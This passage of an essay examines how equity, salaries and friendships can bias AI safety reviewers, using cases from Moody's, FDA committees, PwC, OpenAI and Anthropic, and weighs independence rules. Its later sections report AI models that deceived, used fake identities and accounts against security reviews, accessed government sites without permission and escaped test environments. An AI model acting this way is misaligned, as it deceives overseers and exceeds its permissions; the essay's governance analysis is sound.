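Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that Moody's more generous ratings predicted fewer defaults, as they should have if Moody's had become better at spotting sound companies. The shift was also larger for clients that brought in a lot of business, and for bonds near the top of an S&P rating class, whose issuers had more to gain from a slightly better rating from Moody's.

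The shareholdings of two senior Moody's executives more than doubled between December 2000 and December 2002. The chief executive, John Rutherford, went from 178,266 shares to 396,303, and the head of global ratings, Raymond McDaniel, from 74,169 to 193,070. Moody's didn't noticeably increase the share of equity it granted to employees as a whole, so analysts' own options probably don't fully explain the change in ratings. A former employee, Mark Froeba, testified that managers gave compliant analysts better reviews, promotions, bonuses and option grants, and gave uncooperative analysts less. If he was right, the executives' financial stakes led to pressure on the analysts below them.

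An AI company's equity could affect a safety review in the same way. A reviewer who owns few shares might have a manager who owns many. Kedia and colleagues also point out that a manager can measure revenue every quarter, while it can take years to learn whether a rating was good. It can also take years to learn whether a safety assessment was good.

The comparison covers one company and one event, so something else that changed at Moody's around 2000 could explain part of the shift. Moody's executives denied that its culture had changed. Kedia and colleagues ruled out growing competition from the smaller agency Fitch as the whole explanation. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) adds some support. It found that Moody's was also more generous than its rivals to companies in which its two largest long-term shareholders had important investments. Those two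 shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's.

### Drug advisers and the kind of tie

The US Food and Drug Administration often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. These experts are closer to safety reviewers than rating analysts are, and some have financial ties to the company that wants to sell the drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

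Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with such a tie would have about a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias. For members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 83%.

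Committee members with an ownership interest only in the sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to a press release about The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). AJMC reported that Pham-Kanter told a later conference that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%. That figure is close to the one for advisory boards, so it may overstate the effect of shares alone.

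Companies probably invite experts who already like their drugs to join their advisory boards, and people tend to buy shares in companies they believe in. Some of these members might therefore have voted for the drug even without a tie. This could also help explain why experts who worked for several competing companies voted much like everyone else, since they may not have preferred any one of them. But their ties also gave them competing interests. A member who owned equal amounts of stock in two rivals, for example, would have less to gain from favouring either.

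*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) examines the same kind of committee and gives even less reason to treat all ties alike. Under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, it found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics were more strongly related to their votes. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that an exclusive stake in the company under review can bias a vote, but poor evidence that every financial link to an industry does.

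### Thousands of broken rules at PwC

Accountants treat even a small direct holding in an audit client as a breach of independence. In 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered an investigation of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) after finding that accountants in its Tampa office had owned securities of the firm's audit clients. The law firm Lankler Siffert & Wohl supervised the investigation and published the results in *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2000).

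PwC staff reported 8,064 breaches, and 1,301 of the firm's 2,698 partners (48%) had at least one. More than half the breaches involved mutual funds, and almost a third involved shares. Investigators then checked the holdings of a random sample of partners and found that most had failed to report at least one breach, so the true total was higher.

The investigation didn't show that PwC's audits were biased. The lawyers did not assess whether the holdings had affected any audits, and no such effect came to their attention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*, PwC's leaders said that most of the breaches involved accountants who did no work for the client concerned. If so, those accountants couldn't have biased that client's audit. The database also didn't record what the holdings were worth, and it counted five funds from the same fund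 family as five breaches.

PwC classified about 46% of the breaches as results of the 1998 merger of Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand. The merger could put a partner at one firm in breach for shares they already owned in a client of the other. The lawyers found that roughly a quarter of the merger classifications they checked were wrong, but many people had clearly broken the rules without buying anything.

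Some of the accountants had forgotten about their investments, and a forgotten holding can't influence a verdict or compromise its owner's independence in fact. An AI company's reviewer is very unlikely to forget equity that makes up much of their wealth. PwC's leaders insisted that the breaches had not impaired any audits. The investigation didn't establish whether they were right, because nobody compared audits by accountants who held a client's shares with audits by those who didn't.

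### Equity promised to charity

Many people at Anthropic plan to give away much of their equity. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic has also matched employees' donations of equity, at three to one on up to half of their equity for relatively early employees, and at one to one on up to a quarter for later employees.

A pledge reduces what the reviewer personally stands to lose. Suppose a reviewer has $1 million of shares and pledges half to charity, and the company matches the pledge three for one, also in shares. The charities are then due to receive $2 million of shares. A 10% fall in the share price costs the reviewer $50,000 instead of $100,000, but it costs the charities $200,000. A reviewer who cares as much about a dollar for charity as a dollar of their own therefore has two and a half times as much at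 stake as before the pledge.

Reviewers may also find a financial motive easier to justify to themselves when the money is for charity. Kunda's work suggests that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it. Few reviewers could justify a doubtful release on the grounds that it will pay for a bigger house, but they could much more easily do so if they think the company's success will pay for malaria treatment or AI safety research.

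Some employees reply that their own equity hardly matters. If colleagues have pledged billions of dollars to causes these employees support, they would want the company to succeed almost as much without their own shares. That is probably true of someone who cares only about the total going to charity, but it doesn't apply to any equity the reviewer means to keep. It also means that the pledges could make even a reviewer with no equity dependent on the company.

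The effect of a pledge to charity depends on whether the reviewer has handed over the shares and whether the charity has sold them. Once the charity has sold them, a fall in their price can no longer hurt it, but if the reviewer has only promised to give shares after a future listing, every verdict before then can affect how much the charity receives.

### Shares in other AI companies

A reviewer who owns no shares in the company under review can still have money in the AI industry. Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published when he left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to work on the design of Claude's character. He wrote that equity could make someone less willing to push for things that would harm an AI company's business, and that other investments linked to AI could have the same effect less directly. He already held shares in several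 listed companies linked to AI. He planned to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's equity and the wider industry lost value, but recognised that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

The direction of the bias depends on what the reviewer finds. If only one company's model has a fault, customers may move to a competitor, and a reviewer with shares in that competitor would profit from a harsh verdict. If the fault probably affects every advanced model, the same verdict could lead to new regulation and lower the value of the whole industry. Shares in a chipmaker that supplies all the AI companies would hardly lose value after the first finding but could lose a lot after the second. A reviewer with such shares might therefore judge one company's faults fairly but be slow to accept that a fault affects the whole industry.

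Small indirect holdings matter much less. Suppose a reviewer has $500,000 in a fund that keeps 3% of its money in the company under review, which gives the reviewer an indirect stake of $15,000. If an objection has a one in five chance of lowering the share price by 10%, its expected cost to the reviewer is $300, or less if the rest of the fund benefits. The rules that applied to PwC's accountants similarly let them own a fund that held a client's shares, as long as the fund itself wasn't a client and their indirect interest in that client was no more than 5% of their net worth.

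### OpenAI's exit terms

Vested equity gives a reviewer a financial stake in the company, and it also gives the company leverage over the reviewer if the company can take it back. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to disclose that it existed or ever to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose all the equity they had already earned. Some received letters giving them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep it.

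These terms put financial pressure on critics, because OpenAI could choose to cancel their equity. Suppose a departing reviewer with $2 million of vested equity thought there was a 10% chance that the company would cancel it after public criticism. The expected cost of speaking would be $200,000, five times the $40,000 in the earlier example, where a reviewer with the same holding risked only a fall in the share price. The threat also reached people who had already left, who were otherwise hard to pressure because the company could no longer dismiss them.

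Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few employees would accept such a loss, and those who signed couldn't tell the public why they were silent.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it, although Vox then published company documents that had his signature and allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Even if OpenAI never used this power, it could still have pressured departing employees to sign, because they had to decide without knowing whether the company would use it.

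OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. A former reviewer can now call an OpenAI model unsafe without risking all of their equity. But if investors believe the criticism, the shares will still lose value.

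## Why the same influence is strong in one reviewer and weak in another

A threat of dismissal may silence one employee but hardly worry a colleague, who may instead stand to lose half a million dollars if the share price falls. How strongly an influence acts on a reviewer depends largely on six things: the size of the possible loss relative to the reviewer's means, how likely the verdict is to be decisive, how directly a reward follows the verdict, how ambiguous the evidence is, who will see the reasoning, and opposing influences such as reputation and mission.

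### A junior and a senior reviewer

The expected costs of dismissal and of a fall in the share price are both in dollars, so they can be added. For example, two internal reviewers at the same AI company might each be thinking of objecting to a release. For the junior reviewer, objecting adds a 5% chance of losing $300,000 through dismissal. The senior reviewer is hard to replace and would quickly find another job, so objecting adds only a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The junior reviewer owns $20,000 of equity and the senior reviewer owns $5 million. Blocking the release would lower the share price by 10%, and either reviewer's objection has a 20% chance of being decisive.

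| Expected cost of objecting | Junior reviewer | Senior reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 5% × $300,000 = $15,000 | 1% × $50,000 = $500 |
| Fall in equity | $20,000 × 10% × 20% = $400 | $5 million × 10% × 20% = $100,000 |
| Total | $15,400 | $100,500 |

Objecting costs the senior reviewer more than six times as much in dollars as it costs the junior reviewer. The risk of dismissal accounts for almost none of the senior reviewer's cost but 97% of the junior reviewer's. A staff survey about retaliation, like the ones at Boeing, would therefore detect only the junior reviewer's problem.

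Dollars are a poor measure of influence when one person is much richer than the other. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a chance p of losing an amount L out of total wealth W is as bad as a certain loss of this share of it:

1 − (1 − L/W)^p

If the junior reviewer has $400,000 in total and the senior one $6 million, including the shares, objecting is as bad as a certain loss of 6.8% of their wealth for the junior reviewer and 1.7% for the senior one. The junior reviewer's reason to keep quiet is now about four times as strong as the senior reviewer's. The assumption is crude, and some rich people mind losing money very much, but it shows why a large holding alone is weak evidence that its owner is dependent.

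### The chance of being decisive

A small chance of blocking the release makes objecting cheaper for a shareholder, but it also makes objecting less useful. Let H be the most that a reviewer would pay to stop the release, E the fall in the value of their equity if it is stopped, D the expected cost of retaliation, and P the chance that their objection is decisive. Objecting is worthwhile if P × H is greater than P × E + D, which means that

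H > E + D/P

The reviewer loses E only if the objection stops the release, which is also the only case in which it prevents the harm, so P doesn't affect the balance between the two. Retaliation can follow an objection that fails, so it matters more as P falls. With a 20% chance of being decisive, the junior reviewer should object if stopping the release is worth more than $77,000 to them, and the senior one if it is worth more than $502,500. If the chance is only 2%, these figures rise to $752,000 for the junior reviewer and $525,000 for the senior one. A junior reviewer whose objections rarely succeed may therefore need to care more about stopping the release than a colleague with millions of dollars at stake. However, the formula uses the same probability of retaliation whether or not the objection succeeds, and a manager may be angrier if it does.

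### Rewards, ambiguity and readers

A reward has more influence if it follows the verdict quickly and reliably. A $20,000 bonus on the day of a release gives a reviewer a clear reason to approve it. If the reviewer owns shares instead, the effect of any one verdict is hard to see, because the share price also depends on competitors, interest rates and the work of everyone else at the company. Quick rewards also make it easier to learn which verdicts pay. An auditor in Gujarat could learn within a year or two which reports brought repeat business, but a lenient safety reviewer may never learn whether leniency raised the share price. However, a bonus is easier to notice, and a careful reviewer can deliberately resist it.

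Even a strong influence has little effect if every reasonable reading of the evidence supports the same verdict. If a reviewer could reasonably put the chance of disaster anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the company's limit is 2%, wishful thinking won't change the verdict. If the reasonable range runs from 0.5% to 8%, a reviewer could defend either approving or objecting.

AI risk reports often leave that much room for interpretation. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) gave no precise probability of catastrophe because staff did not understand the possible routes to one well enough to agree on a figure. It called the risk very low but not completely negligible. A later report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, again called the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised a risk rating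 because of uncertainty, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A label this broad makes it easy for a reviewer to agree sincerely at several different levels of risk.

A reviewer who expects experts to read the reasoning has a reason to avoid weak arguments. But the effect depends on whose good opinion the reviewer wants. Someone who writes only for an executive eager to launch may put more care into pleasing that executive than into the analysis. Readers can also make allowances for a conflict of interest if they know about it. Anthropic had a Claude model check the draft of its August 2026 report for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and opened by disclosing that its author was a Claude model. The disclosure was useful because Anthropic trained Claude, even though Claude owns no shares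 and has no salary to lose.

Reputation can offset the influence of money and fear. A researcher known for warning about a danger would look foolish if they approved a report that overlooked it. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, so readers can tell if he softens that view. He and Anthropic also agreed that he could write freely about AI in general but would need its approval to publish anything about his work there. A reviewer under the same terms would be least free to write about what they were reviewing.

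A sense of mission offsets these pressures less reliably. Someone who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to object to a dangerous release, but they also have a reason to approve it if they believe the world will be safer if this company stays ahead of its rivals.

### Why friendship has no row in the table

A colleague's friendship has no market price. Asking reviewers how much money would make up for losing a friend wouldn't help much, because many would refuse to name a sum. Their choices are only a rough guide to how much they value the friendship, since a reviewer who turns down a job paying $40,000 more a year may be staying for the friends on the team, the work itself or the short commute.

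It is also hard to estimate how likely an objection is to end a friendship, because some authors take criticism well and respect the critic more afterward. A personal tie can also change how a reviewer reads the evidence without the reviewer thinking about what they might lose, so even an accurate estimate of that loss would leave out part of the tie's effect.

The totals in the table are therefore too low by an unknown amount. If the junior reviewer started last month and the senior one hired half of the authors, personal ties might matter more to the senior reviewer than the $100,000 does.

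### The argument over equity

Commenters on Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic argued at length about which of these influences matters most. One asked why he felt comfortable taking equity in the company, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The commenter thought it a basic precaution that people in such a position should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Ideally, people with influence over risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies, though this is difficult when those companies make up so much of the stock market. Shares in their own employer create a much bigger conflict than shares in other AI companies, because employees have more influence over their employer's value.

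An Anthropic employee who owned equity said it didn't affect their decisions much. They had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity, and had never noticed the value of their shares influencing them when they argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. They added that if they were motivated by money, they would have put much more effort into reducing their taxes.

This employee thought that people's social and professional surroundings distorted their judgement far more than equity did, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, for example, could easily affect someone's views on AI ten times as much as equity. The employee admitted to other biases too, such as wanting to keep a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying having inside information.

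Another commenter objected that introspection doesn't reveal everything that influences people. The employee agreed and said this was why they had also given other reasons. The point about taxes is better evidence, because it concerns what the employee did rather than what they felt. But reducing a tax bill takes hours of deliberate work, while reading an ambiguous test result favourably takes no effort, so someone could easily be too busy to reduce their taxes and still give the test result a favourable reading.

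The employee may well be right that social surroundings matter more. In the experiments with law students and with advisers on fixed pay, people became biased just by taking a side, with little or no money at stake. But this doesn't make equity harmless. One commenter concluded that people should refuse equity and also plan for the bias that comes from spending time with people who agree with each other, and thought this applied to pessimists about AI too.

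Equity is also easier to give up than a circle of friends, and it gives everyone who holds it a stake in the same company's success. Social circles vary more. A reviewer may be too harsh if most of their friends fear AI, or too lenient if most of them build it, so a team drawn from different circles can correct some of its members' errors. A team whose members all own the same shares can't do this as easily. But a company's staff also share an office and many friends, so they share some biases even without equity.

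Some commenters doubted that anyone would put money ahead of the survival of humanity. Another replied that the choice would rarely be that clear, because people are still so bad at measuring the risk from AI. It will seldom be obvious whether a particular decision endangers everyone, or whether a particular objection would help. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear. This is probably the best argument in the exchange for giving up equity, because it holds even if nobody is greedy.

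The commenters also discussed whether owning equity can make a warning more persuasive, since someone who calls for caution at their own expense may seem more sincere. One participant thought this would work better inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a delay will cost all of them money. Outsiders struggle to tell which verdict would benefit the company, and many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. For a public review, it is probably better to have no equity.

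Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Besides bias, he worried that a shareholder might see clearly that the company should drop out of the race to build advanced AI and still not want it to. Refusing equity would do much to solve this, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, but he also valued what it would do for his freedom, security and family. He decided to accept the equity for the time being, talk it over with colleagues and friends, and give it up later if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed. He treated company policy as a separate question. A company could, for example, pay its safety staff the same amount in cash instead of equity, which would be a smaller sacrifice for them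 than giving up a large part of their pay.

Carlsmith was unusually frank about his personal reasons, but his plan leaves someone who owns the equity to decide whether it has become a problem, at a time when it may be worth much more. Neither side had measurements to settle the argument. A company could collect some by asking staff with large and small holdings to estimate the same risk privately, although the two groups would probably also differ in seniority and in how much they believed in the company.

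### The internal review of the pilot report

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the internal review of the company's 2025 pilot report. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the report itself. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had all the information the report's writers had, checked their facts and analyzed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion.

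In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team, called it a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in the work of the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. The team's comments inform decisions by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This makes the team different from internal audit in the Three Lines Model, which answers to the board.

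Some of the evidence was also close to the team's own work. The team deliberately builds models that misbehave so it can study them, and experiments of this kind formed part of the report's case that Opus 4 had no stable dangerous goals. METR thought the report might overstate the strength of those experiments. The team had also already written about the evidence that Opus 4 fell short of a threshold for dangerous abilities, which the report used again. These are mild versions of what accountants call a self-review threat. But the same research gave the team a professional reason to find faults, since it had built its reputation by showing how models can deceive the people who train them.

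The reviewers seem to have been able to disagree openly. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews and that more time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements. Anthropic published without waiting for a consensus. It also said that working with both review teams led to substantial changes in its account of the dangers and to changes in how it trains its models. Anthropic prepared a redacted version of the internal review for the public, but METR could compare it with the unredacted draft.

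Most of the factors that make an influence strong were weak in this case. The model was already in use, and Anthropic described the report as "not currently load-bearing", because Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which the policy would have required such a report. Criticising the argument could not delay a launch. A few paragraphs of doubt about a pilot exercise would hardly have affected the value of any equity Ziegler and Hubinger held. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report's conclusion did not cover.

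The stakes were small. If the reviewers had found Opus 4 dangerous, Anthropic might have had to withdraw a product that customers were using, but nobody involved seems to have thought the evidence came close to supporting that finding. METR also judged the risk to be low, which makes it more likely that Ziegler and Hubinger were right.

The pilot review is much weaker evidence that the reviewers were independent. By the counterfactual test, anyone's dependence is close to zero if the consequences are trivial, or if the evidence is so reassuring that almost any competent reviewer would approve. The pilot review nearly met both conditions.

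One reviewer might always report what they believe, while another approves whenever an objection would cost them more than $50,000. Both would write the same review of a report like this one, including the same criticisms of details, so a reader can't tell from the review which of them wrote it. The agreement between the internal and outside reviews therefore shouldn't count for or against Ziegler and Hubinger.

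In the exercise, the internal reviewers had the same information as the authors, but a question from METR exposed the company's mistake about training pressure on the model's reasoning. Dependence may have had nothing to do with this, since people inside a company often assume that someone else has checked. The missed mistake is still a reason to want an outside reviewer, even if the internal team is completely honest.

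Later reviews by the same team should be more informative as models approach the point where a report could stop a release. The report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave the Stress-Testing team in redacted form, was part of Anthropic's formal policy, covered a more capable model and found a higher risk.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a much more costly decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the article says.

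Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's newest model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

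The news came at an awkward time for OpenAI, one day before its annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. A safety verdict that drives customers away is better evidence of independence than agreement with a pilot report, because a reviewer who always gave in to commercial pressure would not have reached that verdict.

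How strongly an objection suggests that a reviewer is independent depends on how bad the test results were. If they were terrible, even most dependent reviewers would have objected. If 99% of independent reviewers and 90% of dependent ones would object to such a model, an objection raises the chance that a reviewer is independent only from 50% to about 52%. If the model was a borderline case, and 60% of independent reviewers but only 15% of dependent ones would object, the chance rises from 50% to 80%. Jain's words suggest a borderline case, while the reports of high levels of deception suggest something worse. Outsiders would need the test results to tell which it was.

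It is also unclear whether releasing the model would have been better for OpenAI. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. Another such incident could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Joshua Saxe, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, argued that OpenAI had made an earlier training pause simply out of self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that hack their way out of their test environments and create legal liability.

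A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted people to think its technology was too powerful to release. Jackson expected critics to say this but doubted it, partly because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous. Investors also seemed to be reacting badly to talk about unsafe models, so the publicity might have hurt OpenAI more than it helped. The company planned to build later versions from the same underlying model, so it gave up some months of sales rather than everything it had spent on development.

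The researchers who raised the concerns may have faced less pressure than the commercial stakes suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and he was due to give the main speech at the conference the next day. Executives from several AI companies, including OpenAI's president, were also about to meet President Trump at the White House, while the industry was under pressure to answer for the misuse of its models. Objecting is less risky for an employee when the boss is publicly calling for caution than when the boss wants to launch. The researchers' equity could still have lost value, but nothing public shows how much they owned or whether they thought about it.

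One costly objection is also weak evidence about the approvals that came before it. OpenAI had already released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. On the day the cancellation became public, Jackson notes, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations this model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's reviewers may have missed this behaviour, seen it and thought it acceptable, or objected and been overruled. An outsider would need to know what the reviewers wrote before the release, and whether they applied the same standard to both models, to learn whether commercial pressure affected that approval.

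## What independence rules remove and what they leave

Independence rules apply to a reviewer's circumstances because a company or regulator can't see whether fear, friendship or money shaped a particular verdict. The rules can cover whom reviewers report to, which cases they take, what they own, how long they stay in the job and what they tell readers. Each kind of rule weakens some influences and leaves others unchanged.

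| Rule | Influence it weakens | Influence it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | Pressure from the authors' managers | Pressure from the top, equity, friendship | Reviewers hear about problems later |
| Recusal | One reviewer's known tie or holding | Undeclared ties, colleagues' loyalty | Loss of a well-informed reviewer |
| Divestment or cash pay | Equity | Salary, friendship | Higher cash pay or fewer recruits |
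| Rotation and cooling-off | Long relationships, hope of a job | Shares, the professional circle | Loss of knowledge about the company |
| Disclosure | None directly | All of them | Readers may misjudge the discount |

### Separate reporting lines

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems such as the controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. The worse the harm a failure could cause, the more independent the assessor must be from the people who did the work. An independent person is enough if a failure could cause only a minor injury. If it could cause a serious permanent injury or a single death, the assessor must be an independent person or department. The standard requires an independent department or organisation if several people could die, and an independent organisation if very many could. Where it allows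 two options, the company must choose the more independent one if the design is unusually new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

An independent person, in this sense, takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent organisation has its own management and resources, though a large company can sometimes meet that requirement with a sufficiently separate internal unit. On this scale, a model that might contribute to a catastrophe would need an independent organisation, and that requirement would be beyond dispute if the model were also novel.

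These definitions deal with management but not with shares or friendship. In the earlier example, objecting had an expected cost of $15,400 for the junior reviewer and $100,500 for the senior one. If a separate reporting line cut the added risk of dismissal by four fifths for both, the junior reviewer's cost would fall to $3,400, but the senior reviewer's would fall only to $100,100, because nearly all of it comes from equity.

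Reviewers who report separately also need separate funding. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

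Under that arrangement, the person deciding on a waiver has no launch date to meet, and the shuttle programme can't cut their budget for refusing. But the investigation board had also traced much of the schedule pressure to headquarters, which had staked NASA's credibility on finishing a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. An authority funded by headquarters still depends on people who wanted the shuttle to fly. An AI company has the same problem if its reviewers stop reporting to product managers and instead report to a chief executive who has promised investors a release. Reporting to the board of directors is better, but directors also have commitments to meet.

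Independence rules can separate reviewers' pay from the results of the business they review. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the major economies, adopted principles on pay in 2009, after the banking crisis. Under these principles, banks should pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas those staff oversee. A risk manager whose bonus comes out of a trading desk's profits has a reason to let the desk take more risk, and this rule removes it. The accompanying standards call for banks to judge risk staff mainly by how well they meet the aims of their own function.

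Under the same standards, a large part of the bonuses of senior executives, and of others who materially affect a bank's risks, was also supposed to be paid in shares, to make them care about the bank's long-term value. A chief risk officer could therefore follow every rule and still have a large financial stake in the bank. That may be reasonable if the main danger is that the bank will fail, because shareholders lose money when it does. It is less reasonable for an AI company, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares in it.

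An AI company could easily copy the useful part of independence rules by paying reviewers no launch bonuses and keeping product managers out of decisions about reviewers' raises. The main drawback of separation is that people tell reviewers less once reviewers stop attending their meetings.

### Recusal

A reviewer who recuses themselves leaves a particular case to someone else. This works when an influence affects only one reviewer, such as marriage to an author, but not when all the reviewers share it. If an AI company excused every internal reviewer who owned its equity, it might have nobody left.

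Recusal rules also work only if someone knows about the tie. A reviewer in a secret relationship with an author can recuse only by giving a reason or inviting guesses about it, so a company should let reviewers step aside without telling their colleagues why. But this also lets a reviewer who has seen bad results avoid reporting them. One remedy is to ask for recusals before anyone sees the evidence and to count them.

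Full recusal wastes what the reviewer knows, and the remaining reviewers may still favour their absent colleague's friends, as the Swedish fellowship scores suggested. A company can keep more of that knowledge by splitting the job, as with the professor who points out the likely weak spots in a former student's work and leaves the verdict to someone else.

### Divestment and cash pay

Selling shares in the company almost completely removes the influence of equity, but reviewers can't always sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that many of these companies are still private, which makes it hard for former employees to sell at short notice. Handing the shares to a trustee doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer knows they still own any shares the trustee can't sell.

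A reviewer who can choose when to sell their shares has a reason to hold back bad news until after the sale. A company could fix the sale dates in advance, or buy the shares back at the last funding round's price when someone joins the review team.

Selling shares once doesn't remove a reviewer's financial stake for long if the company keeps paying in shares. A reviewer who sells everything in January and then receives $500,000 of equity a year will hold $1 million again after two years, even at a constant share price. Cash pay prevents this but looks like a bad deal when the company's shares have been rising fast. Someone who chose $500,000 in cash over equity at Anthropic in September 2025 would have missed a near doubling in the equity's value over five months. The company can offer more cash to make up for the lost chance of a gain, but some good reviewers will still prefer another team.

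A reviewer paid in cash instead of shares still has a salary to lose. Cash pay may even increase the fear of dismissal, since someone with a fortune in vested shares could live without the salary. A reviewer who has sold such shares is in a better position than one who never had them, because they have the savings without the financial stake in the company.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation replaces a reviewer after a fixed time. A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a company and reviewing it, in either order. Since the Enron scandal, American law has made the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years. If a company hires someone from its audit team as finance chief, or for certain other senior jobs, the law also bars that person's old accounting firm from auditing the company for a year.

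Rotation limits how long a reviewer and the company's staff have to become friends, and it gives the next reviewer a chance to catch the last one's mistakes. It also interrupts the gradual accommodation that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues described, because a new reviewer has no earlier decisions to defend. But a reviewer who rotates off after five years would still work on 10 to 20 risk reports, at one every three to six months.

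Limits on tenure achieve little if the company still picks the successor. Gujarat's auditors were misreporting pollution on a large scale even though the state already barred audit firms from staying with a factory for more than three years in a row. The trial made audit reports more accurate through other changes, including paying auditors centrally.

A new reviewer also has to start again. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. A replacement would have to ask for that information, and might not know it existed.

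Making people wait before they review a former employer gives friendships time to fade and spares them the awkwardness of judging their own recent work. It does nothing about shares they kept. Their knowledge also goes stale during the wait, and a researcher who left an AI company two years ago may never have worked with the methods its current models depend on. Making reviewers wait before they can join a company they reviewed weakens a different motive, which is to go easy on the company in the hope of being hired.

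Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, as in finance, for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. They would relax these where a long wait would exclude too many people. A recent employee could then do a narrow technical job within an audit that someone else leads. They recognise that this person might lead in name only while the former employee runs the audit, so they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Having to sign gives lead auditors a reason to check the work, but they still may not understand it.

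### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, and bodies that write standards for AI evaluation have adopted it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's industry department, says evaluators should at a minimum report potential conflicts of interest, their methods and the limits of their results. Disclosure doesn't remove any influence on a reviewer, but it can help readers judge how far to discount a verdict.

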